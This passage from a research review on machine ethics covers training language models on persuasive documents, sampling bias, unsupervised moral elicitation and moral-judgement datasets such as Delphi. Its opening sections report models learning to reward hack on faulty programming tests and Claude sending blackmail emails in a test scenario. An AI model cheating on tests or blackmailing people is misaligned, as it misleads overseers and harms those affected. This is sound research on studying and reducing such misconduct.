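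Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended its opinion in debates, and approved of its own cheating when shown it. The researchers then gave the model programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass, and rewarded it for passing.

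The documents made the outcome worse. The researchers combined ten measures of misconduct into one score and repeated the training several times.

| How the model learned to cheat | Misconduct score in each run |
|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| After the documents | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Models given the inoculation prompt instead scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The model trained on the documents therefore described cheating as harmless, but after learning to cheat it behaved as though cheating were linked to being bad.

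The researchers suspect that the original training text had already tied cheating to bad character too firmly for the new documents to undo. To check whether documents could create a link where none existed, they wrote about 19,000 more, which claimed that models that hack rewards prefer *consequentialist* ethics, the view that the outcomes of an act determine whether it is right. They then tested four versions of Llama on moral dilemmas:

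- The original model and the model that had only learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons at similar rates.
- The model that had only read the documents was not much different.
- The model that had read the documents *and* learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons much more often.

This is probably the clearest experiment showing how a model can adopt a moral view from text. The documents described the ethics of a certain kind of AI, and the model adopted those ethics only after other training had turned it into that kind of AI. Jose and Stastny cite a similar result from another team, in which documents linked a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values, and training a model to have one then brought out the other.

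The experiment used only one model and one set of programming problems, and its 200 million tokens of documents are few compared with the trillions in a large training corpus. A developer who used more text, or who adjusted all of the model's internal numbers instead of adding a small set of new ones, might get a different result. The result is also compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' more encouraging findings. Their documents and later training both pushed the model towards good conduct, whereas Jose and Stastny wanted documents to cancel the effects of training that pushed the other way.

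Other work from 2026 gives mixed support for shaping a model's conduct by training it on documents. According to Jose and Stastny, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's scores on tests that resembled the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in step-by-step reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues found that such documents added nothing to training on conversations based on a constitution. How much a model learns from descriptions of good conduct probably depends on the amount of text, the later training and how closely the test resembles the documents. No study has yet separated the effects of these factors.

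### Playing a villain

A model can write a persuasive speech for a murderer without adopting the murderer's values. The loss rewards a base model for writing such speeches well, and post-training does not necessarily remove the skill. Pretending to hold a view may even protect a model from adopting it. In *Believe It or Not*, models that treated a false claim as a role to play during training did not come to believe it, while models that only read a notice that the claim was false did. Inoculation prompting may work for a similar reason, since the instruction gives the model an explanation for its bad behaviour that applies only in that situation.

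But a model can also play a role when it should not. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated their test as a dramatic story, then it sent its blackmail emails much as it would have written a scene for a scheming computer. A model with access to real email could harm someone this way even if it were only playing a role.

Developers therefore have a reason to make the assistant's character hard to change, which may make the villains it writes less convincing. In one method, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on instructions to stop at nothing to reach its goals, each paired with a thoroughly ethical reply. This was especially effective at reducing misconduct. It also teaches the model to respond ethically when asked to be ruthless, which would likely make it worse at writing ruthless characters, though the researchers did not test its fiction.

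A model that plays villains unconvincingly would be a problem for anyone using it to study the views in its training text. Suppose a historian asks an assistant to defend slavery as a planter would have in 1850. If the reply is full of doubts, they may come from post-training rather than from anything planters wrote. The historian would do better with a base model or the planters' own letters.

### Drift towards the ideal

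A model's answers may mix what is common with what is good, even when nobody asks for a moral opinion. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with "glubbing", an invented hobby that no model could have read about. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of the hours that 100 people spend glubbing, which averaged about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. They then asked the model either for the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and did this 100 times for each way of assigning grades.

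| Which hours got the best grades | Average the model reported | Average of the samples it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Lower | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Those near the middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 identified the average correctly in every case, but its samples shifted towards the numbers with good grades. Downward shifts were much larger than upward ones, which the theory does not explain. In further tests with averages from 45 to 545, the samples were always higher when high numbers had the good grades than when low numbers did. Telling the model to avoid the bias did not remove it. An earlier experiment, which asked people about a hobby called "flubbing", found the same tendency in the first number that came to mind.

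The grades make the test somewhat artificial, because someone who sees a grade beside each number of hours may reasonably suppose that the grades matter to the question. The 2025 extension of the study therefore also covers 500 real subjects, such as hours of television a day. The researchers asked for the average amount, the ideal amount and a plain answer. For the 444 subjects that gave usable results, GPT-4's plain answer was on the ideal side of its average 304 times (68%, compared with 50% expected by chance).

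GPT-4's post-training might have caused the drift by teaching the model to give wholesome answers, so the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Post-training increased the drift in every pair, but most of the base models already showed it, and larger models showed more of it.

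Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model tended to give small numbers whatever the scale. The researchers also gave it 36 everyday questions from the research on people, and 32 of its 36 plain answers were between 2 and 6. For calories eaten in a day, it reported an average of 2,400 and an ideal of 2,000, but its plain answer was 3.7. For dollars cheated on taxes, the average was 508, the ideal 0 and the plain answer 2.88. A program that answered "3" to every question would have been on the ideal side of these averages 26 times out of 36, compared with 24 for the model. These answers give no support to the theory. They also undermine the researchers' finding that the model's ideals have almost no correlation with people's, which relies on the same questions. The 500 subjects used similar wording, so the tendency toward small numbers may have inflated those results too.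 It cannot explain the glubbing result, where the samples followed the grades.

Sivaprasad and colleagues leave open where the ideals come from. One possible source is reporting bias. Much of what people write about sleep, exercise and vegetables is advice, so a base model's training data may mention the recommended amount more often than the usual one. The drift would then reflect what health writers recommend, and would not require the model to have a preference of its own.

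The drift could do harm whatever its cause. When the researchers had a model act as a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms, 26 of its estimates fell on the ideal side of its own average, and the ideal was usually the shorter time. A hospital that relied on such estimates to plan bed use would run out of beds.

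## Can endorsed values be found in a model without human labels?

Researchers have several methods for extracting moral judgements from a language model without *human labels*, answers that people have marked as right or wrong. If one set of judgements stood out inside a model, a researcher could extract it without first deciding which writers to trust. In simple cases, the extracted judgements match most people's. But the methods seem to find whichever pattern is most prominent when the model processes the questions it is given, and the most prominent view is not always the one people endorse.

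### The moral direction

A language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Sentences with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so researchers can treat them as points on a map with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, searched this map for a line running from wrong to right. They used BERT, an early model, and took four steps:

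1. They chose 54 verbs that an earlier method had rated as good, bad or neutral, such as "smile", "murder" and "go".
2. They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I murder?" and "Is it okay to murder?", and averaged the embeddings.
3. They ran *principal component analysis*, which finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out.
4. They scored new phrases by their position along this line:

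score = **u** · **m**

Here **u** is the phrase's embedding and **m** is the line's direction, which they called the *moral direction*. They rescaled the scores so that "kill people" received −1.

The researchers then asked 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people online, from ten countries, yes-or-no questions about the same actions. The model's scores correlated with people's answers at 0.78 for the first group and 0.79 for the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

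| Action | Model | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The score depends on more than the verb, since killing time was scored as acceptable. But eating meat scored as badly as stealing, so the line may partly measure something other than morality. The worst-scoring of the 54 verbs were violent ("kill", "slaughter") and the best were friendly ("congratulate", "welcome"), so the line could reflect how pleasant an action sounds, since pleasant-sounding actions are often right. That would fit the low score for having savings, but not the low score for helping old people.

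The results also depended heavily on the choice of verbs. The line accounted for 25.64% of the spread between the points with the chosen verbs, but 14.73% on average with randomly chosen ones. With the random verbs, the scores correlated moderately with people's answers or not at all. By picking verbs that differed mainly in how good or bad they were, the researchers had largely determined what the method would find. They also had to decide which end of the line meant "right", because principal component analysis doesn't determine that.

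Schramowski and colleagues described the scores as biases the model had picked up from an unknown group of writers. They did not claim to have found moral truth, and they warned against using such models for moral advice.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

A newer method looks for a set of answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it *Internal Coherence Maximization*, or ICM. A researcher supplies a list of claims, and the method labels each one "True" or "False" so as to make this score as high as possible:

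score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each claim, the method shows a base model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the label in question. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

mutual predictability = Σ log *P*(label *i* | claim *i*, all the other labelled claims)

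The researcher also supplies simple rules about contradictions. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
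4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1 for simplicity.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
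| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

Labelling everything "True" gives the best mutual predictability, because a model given three "True" labels predicts a fourth. The penalty for contradictions rules this out. The labelling in the second row, which favours both lying and cheating, contains no contradictions and is fairly predictable, since a model given three reversed answers can predict the fourth. It scores worse only because people rarely write that lying is more harmless than honesty, so the model gives those labels a lower probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposite values therefore returns here, and what the model has learned from its corpus resolves it.

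With thousands of claims there are far too many possible labellings to check, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
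4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it still accepts the change with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a number that shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes for the worse early on helps the search escape a poor starting point. The method then repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.

Wen and colleagues trained a small model on ICM's labels to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. It was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the same model trained on the correct answers. They also gave ICM a task it ought to fail, in which they pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun but asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Always choosing the sun poem would have been a coherent labelling, but nothing in the question suggested it. ICM can therefore recover only ideas that the model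 already associates with the question.

### How well the labels match people's moral judgements

Moral judgements seem to be something we can elicit from a model without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) on four open base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They used 2,024 claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' moral judgements. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time, more often than labels from the chatbot version of the same model did.

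They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios that its makers sorted by moral theory. The "before" column below shows how often each base model's answers matched the human labels without being given examples.

| Kind of scenario | Model | Before | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
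| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

These models are old and mostly small, so current ones would probably agree with people more often.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning, which ICM brings out. Some of the improvement may instead come from seeing any examples at all, since even badly labelled ones show the model what kind of task it faces. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM mattered, using Wen and colleagues' datasets. Showing a base model two examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Adding two simple steps, reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions, raised this to between 83% and 100%. Alizadeh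 and colleagues did not try random labels, so it is unclear how much of Mistral's rise from 67% to 96% came from coherence.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's original results. On one dataset, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% during the search, and a researcher without human labels would not have known when to stop.

The utilitarian scenarios improved least. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that these require a model to weigh consequences for several people, but their own example doesn't require this. The model has to say which of two afternoons of hide and seek with a younger brother is "more pleasant". In one, he giggles whenever his sibling finds him, and in the other, he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Reasonable people could choose either, and the question isn't about right and wrong.

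### "Have" and "should have"

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for prejudice. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as women, refugees and people from North Korea. A model made an error if, for example, it denied that a group had a right. The average error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chatbots and 4.1% with ICM.

All the methods made fewer errors when the statements read "should have the right" instead of "have the right". Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models have learned people's aspirations to overcome prejudice. But the difference could also come from an ambiguity in "have the right". "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" can be read as a claim about what the North Korean state allows, so someone who supports that right might still label it "False". "Should have" is more clearly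 normative. Some of the errors with "have" may therefore be accurate descriptions of the world that were scored as prejudice.

ICM also had an advantage in this test because the rights are universal, which makes the correct label for each right the same for all 213 groups. A method that rewards predictable labels will tend to give every group the same answer, regardless of fairness. The rules of a strict caste society are predictable too, so ICM might have scored well on a test based on those rules by treating groups unequally.

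### A consistency test that any feature can pass

The most important objection to methods of this kind predates ICM. It was raised against *contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activity on each. They adjusted this activity to remove the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No", then trained a *probe*, a small program that converts the adjusted activity into a probability that the text is true.

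The training uses no human labels. It relies on the idea that a statement and its denial should have probabilities that add up to 1. If *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> are the probe's probabilities for the two texts, its loss on a question is

[*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>)]² + [min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

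Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this test does not single out knowledge, because a probe can pass it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe can assign probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has the feature, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, as it is for a probe that detects truth.

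The proof shows that such probes are possible, but training might still never produce one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first two, the probe was supposed to detect whether a film review was positive.

- *Random words.* They added "Banana" to the end of half the texts and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the probes learned to detect which word they had added, and the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.
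- *A stated opinion.* They added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", choosing her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly.
- *An implied opinion.* In a test about sorting texts by topic, they described an Alice who always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes gave her wrong answers for texts about companies and answered correctly about everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

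Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may instead have checked whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matched the one in the sentence about Alice. The model would not need to represent Alice's opinion for this, but the probe would still have found something other than the right answer.

They predicted that future methods would have the same weakness. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so a search for consistency might find any of them.

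### Does the objection apply to coherence maximization?

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues does not carry over to ICM. Contrast-consistent search checks each question separately, so labels that follow no pattern can pass. ICM scores labels by how well the model predicts each one from the others, so random labels score low. Wen and colleagues cite this mutual predictability in their answer to Farquhar and colleagues.

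Even with this answer, the experiments raise a problem because mutual predictability rewards any pattern the model can pick up from examples. Those patterns include "True if the text ends in Banana" and the opinions of a person or a political party.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, in effect showed that ICM can find many different moralities. They named a country or an American political affiliation in the prompt and had ICM label survey questions as that group would answer them. They then used the labels as examples for a chatbot, which had to predict the group's most common answers to new questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM worked as well as the group's real answers:

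| Groups | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |

Coherence helped, since the chatbot's accuracy fell by about eight percentage points in both surveys when Mahbub and colleagues used labels that were just as accurate but less coherent. But the same method found one coherent set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans, who disagree about a great deal. The name in the prompt determined which set it found. If a researcher leaves out the name, ICM will still produce a set of answers, but which one will depend on the wording of the questions and the model's training text.

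Relying on coherence can mislead even when the group is known. For Nigeria, ICM's labels at first led to poor predictions, perhaps because the training text contained little by Nigerians. Mahbub and colleagues then added real answers to just four questions, chosen because the model was least certain about them. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%, while the coherence score fell. So the answers that fitted together best in the model were not the ones Nigerians gave.

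*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), tested the objection more directly. It used several methods that need no labels for the task, including contrast-consistent search and a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as examples. When used to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most of the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

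Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with normative political claims, both typically liberal and typically conservative. They wanted scores near the middle for the political claims and extreme scores only for the mathematics. Every method without human labels was about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. They did not run ICM, and they used Llama 3.1 models, so ICM on a current model might do better. Still, ICM can only label a claim "True" or "False", and its score makes no allowance for claims on which people reasonably disagree.

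A theoretical account by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, helps to explain both the successes and the failures. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

coherence = log [*P*(answer 1) × *P*(answer 2 | answer 1) × *P*(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) × ...]

ICM maximises a close variant of this. The most coherent set is then the complete set of answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the base model's training text already contained the missing supervision, and that the method should work when the model's probabilities closely match those of the process that produces the correct answers.

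For arithmetic, that process is calculation, and mistakes by different writers often cancel out. For moral questions, the nearest equivalent is what some group of people would say. ICM should therefore recover a group's views if the model predicts that group well. But the model's probabilities also reflect who writes most and what they leave unsaid, and ICM has no other information to correct for this.

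### Where human choices come back in

None of these methods uses human labels in its central calculation, but people make important choices before and after it.

| Choice | Moral direction | Contrast-consistent search | ICM on moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 54 verbs selected as good, bad or neutral | An existing set of questions | Claims that other researchers collected and filtered |
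| Answer format | "Should I ...?" and similar questions | "Yes" or "No" | "True" or "False" |
| Which labelling counts as right | The researchers name one end of the line "right" | The researchers pick the direction that agrees with known answers more than half the time | The model's reading of words such as "wrong" decides |
| Scoring | Answers from 263 people | The dataset's own labels | Crowdworkers' labels |

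The choice of questions can make any method look better. ETHICS leaves out scenarios its annotators disagreed on, so nearly everyone would agree on the rest. High agreement with its labels shows that a model can recognise conventional morality, but is little evidence about contested questions such as abortion or eating meat.

The wording of ETHICS items gives ICM much of the guidance that human labels would, even though ICM looks the most independent in the third row because the researcher never specifies which labelling is right. The items come with claims such as "What I did was clearly wrong", and the model has learned from its corpus how people use "wrong". ICM is therefore a reasonable way to find out how people use the word, but someone who thinks that most people use it badly would learn nothing from ICM about how it ought to be used.

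Researchers can also let human labels into the method without noticing. Shrivastava and colleagues found this in Wen and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The rule against contradictions used the answer key to decide which responses to a question had to share a label. One question asked for the biggest European city that is not a capital, and the responses London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were all false according to the key, so the method had to label all four "True" or all four "False". A model that knew only that Rome is a capital could therefore label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them.

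### A test for endorsement

A fair test would use a corpus in which the view that people endorse differs from the view that dominates the text. Researchers could privately ask a large group of volunteers what they think of an invented practice, so that the base model could not have learned opinions about it from earlier training data. They could then collect signed texts from the volunteers, assemble three corpora, and train a separate copy of the base model on each.

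| Corpus | What most volunteers think | What most passages express | Label for "The practice is wrong" if the method finds endorsement | Label if it finds prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The practice is wrong | The practice is wrong | True | True |
| B | The practice is wrong | The practice is fine, according to villains and quoted opponents | True | False |
| C | The practice is wrong | The practice is fine, according to a few prolific writers | True | False |

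Existing tests mostly resemble corpus A, in which both kinds of method give the same answer. Corpus B tests whether a method can separate endorsed views from described ones using cues in the text. Corpus C is harder because the method would have to count people instead of passages. The signatures make this possible in principle, as long as every volunteer writes something. The researchers should also test each corpus with the two views swapped, in case a method is simply biased toward condemnation.

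Somebody who doesn't know the volunteers' answers should write the questions and word each one both ways ("The practice is wrong" and "The practice is fine"). The prompt should not name a group, because Mahbub and colleagues' results show that a name can strongly affect the labels. Borrowing from Farquhar and colleagues, the researchers could also add a sentence giving Alice's opinion and check that the labels stay the same. They should compare ICM with random examples, and look at the private answers only after the labels are final.

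There seems to be no published test of this kind. If a method passed, researchers would have some reason to use it on people they can no longer question, such as newspaper writers in a slaveholding society. They would still be assuming that those writers revealed their views in much the same ways as the volunteers did.

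## What do datasets of moral judgements record?

A researcher who cannot tell from a text what its writer endorses can ask people for their moral judgements instead. Most datasets of such judgements pair *scenarios*, short descriptions of what somebody does, with *labels*, which are people's verdicts. People give these verdicts in their own voice, not through satire or fictional characters, but they are often answering a question other than "Do you think this is wrong?", so a label is not always direct evidence of what they endorse.

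### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and receive a moral verdict from a program called Delphi. The developers' paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports, for example, that Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

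Delphi learned these verdicts from the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgements that its developers collected from existing datasets. Most of the judgements came from crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. The developers used templates to turn each judgement into a question and an answer, then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the result. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues assume that the training minimised a loss like the one for next-word prediction, with verdicts in place of words. A model that did this very well would give each verdict about as often as the same crowdworkers would in a poll, and Talat and colleagues point out that nobody should expect more of it.

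Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples left out of its training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given no example judgements. The comparison favours Delphi, because it had trained on labels from the same sources and in the same format. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgements, so the underlying model had presumably already learned a good deal about conventional morality.

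The public was less impressed. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything.

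### Can a program that issues verdicts be merely descriptive?

In 2021 Delphi's developers called it "the first unified model of descriptive ethics". They said it captured the judgements people make and did not lay down moral truths. Talat and colleagues objected that a system that produces moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend. Calling an act wrong means that people ought not to do it, and Delphi's outputs labelled acts as wrong.

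Talat and colleagues developed the objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Delphi's developers had described the Norm Bank as a "moral textbook" for machines, but a tool that only describes people's opinions doesn't need a textbook. A good description of a population should also preserve its conflicting judgements, whereas Delphi gave one verdict per question. Talat and colleagues argued that if Delphi really was a new way of measuring opinion, its developers should have compared it with established methods such as surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments.

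Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, in effect reply in their 2025 paper. They now say that Delphi predicts the judgements of "US participants", and that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white. They release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements. They also defend learning from many people's verdicts on simple cases, arguing that it requires less of the researchers' own moral judgement than choosing general moral principles to write into a program. They follow a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in people's verdicts on particular cases. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible, and that a program would need further principles to correct prejudices that crowdworkers share.

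Much of this dispute is about force, meaning whether the words make a moral judgement or report one. The words "It's wrong" on Delphi's website had the content of a moral claim, but the developers wanted people to read them as a report that American crowdworkers would call the act wrong. Hare called this the inverted-commas use of a moral word, though Delphi's output had no inverted commas to mark it. Talat and colleagues are right that a visitor looking for advice would have taken the words as a verdict, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the page is a poor remedy. The developers could have had the program say "About 80% of our American crowdworkers would call this wrong", which someone could check.

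Whether a model's ethical judgements are normative depends on how people present and use them. A historian could train a model on planters' letters and read its verdicts on slavery purely as evidence of what planters thought. So Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing ethical judgements is normative regardless of context. But even by this standard, the developers' position is not entirely consistent, since they also write in their 2025 paper of a need to teach AI systems "with moral textbooks".

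Delphi seems to describe the moral views of a particular group of people. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires, despite some inconsistencies, tended to mirror the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. This gives some support to the narrower claim of 2025, but not to a claim about people in general.

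Some of the verdicts were not about morality. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee, both for Mormons and for pregnant women. Talat and colleagues object that this lumps together health advice, religious rules and moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues justify their broad selection by citing psychologists who deny that there is a coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That is a fair defence of including judgements about rudeness, but it doesn't justify including advice about allergies.

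### Recording beliefs or applying a standard

Annotators' instructions largely determine what their labels mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of writing these instructions. In *descriptive annotation*, the researcher asks for each annotator's own belief and treats disagreement as information. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs labels of this kind. In *prescriptive annotation*, the researcher writes down a single standard for every annotator to apply, so disagreement means that someone has made a mistake or that the standard is unclear. A social media company that wants to enforce its own policy needs prescriptive labels.

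They demonstrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every annotator label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
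| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed among themselves no more than the first did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. When asked about "criteria" without detailed guidelines, people seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

The second group's 93.7% agreement is no evidence that its members shared a view of hate speech, though researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of good data. An annotator who found the guidelines far too strict would still have followed them. If anyone endorsed the standard, it was the people who wrote it. One advantage of prescriptive labels is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them.

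Labels from the first group are better evidence of endorsement, though two annotators may still disagree because of carelessness rather than a difference in belief. Röttger and colleagues warn that the makers of many datasets neither ask annotators for their personal beliefs nor give them a clear standard to apply, so nobody can tell what the labels represent.

Descriptive labels also require many people. Röttger and colleagues put the number at dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators for each item, and most datasets have far fewer. Suppose that 60% of a population considers an act wrong, and that a researcher asks three people chosen at random and records the majority's answer. The chance that at least two of the three come from the minority is

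0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

The dataset would therefore record the minority's view about a third of the time, and nothing in it would show that the population was divided. With 100 randomly chosen annotators, the researcher could usually estimate the share of the population who condemn the act to within about ten percentage points. With 100 self-selected crowdworkers, her estimate would be equally precise, but it would measure the views of crowdworkers rather than those of the population.

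### Judging facts and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that working out rule violations from people's factual judgements gives different results from asking them what breaks the rule. For example, if a school bans meals with a high sugar content, a researcher could try to avoid moral questions by asking annotators which meals are high in sugar and working out the violations herself, instead of asking which meals break the rule.

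They invented four rules, each of which banned anything that had at least one of three features. For each rule they took 2,000 images or short texts and recruited crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty people answered each kind of question about each item:

- *The factual question.* People saw the three features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. If a person said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation.
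- *The normative question.* People read the rule and said whether the item violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

Logically, the two procedures should give the same result. In all four settings, however, people found more violations when they answered the factual question.

| Setting | What the rule imitated | How much higher the factual labels were, on average | Average difference, ignoring direction |
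|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | An office or school dress code | Under 8 points | About 10 points |
| Comment | An online forum's guidelines | Under 8 points | About 10 points |
| Meal | A school's policy on meals | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |
| Pet | An apartment building's rules on dogs | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |

The points are percentage points of annotators who found a violation. The last column is larger because, for some items, more annotators found a violation when asked the normative question, and those items partly offset the others in the third column.

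A gap of 15 percentage points can reverse a verdict. Suppose 12 of 20 people say a dog in a photograph is large, but only 9 of 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs. A landlord who follows the majority would evict the dog based on the first set of answers but not the second.

The gap was widest where people found the facts debatable. In the Meal setting, the two questions produced significantly different labels for 38% of all items, but for 63% of the items on which at least a fifth of annotators had disagreed about the facts. Uncertainty alone cannot explain the gap, because doubts about whether a meal was sugary should have affected both kinds of answer equally.

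Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. People who answered the factual question might have lacked context, since an outfit can seem revealing at the office and modest at a party. The researchers told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but the gap remained. Asking for the verdict before or after the reasons made no significant difference, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation.

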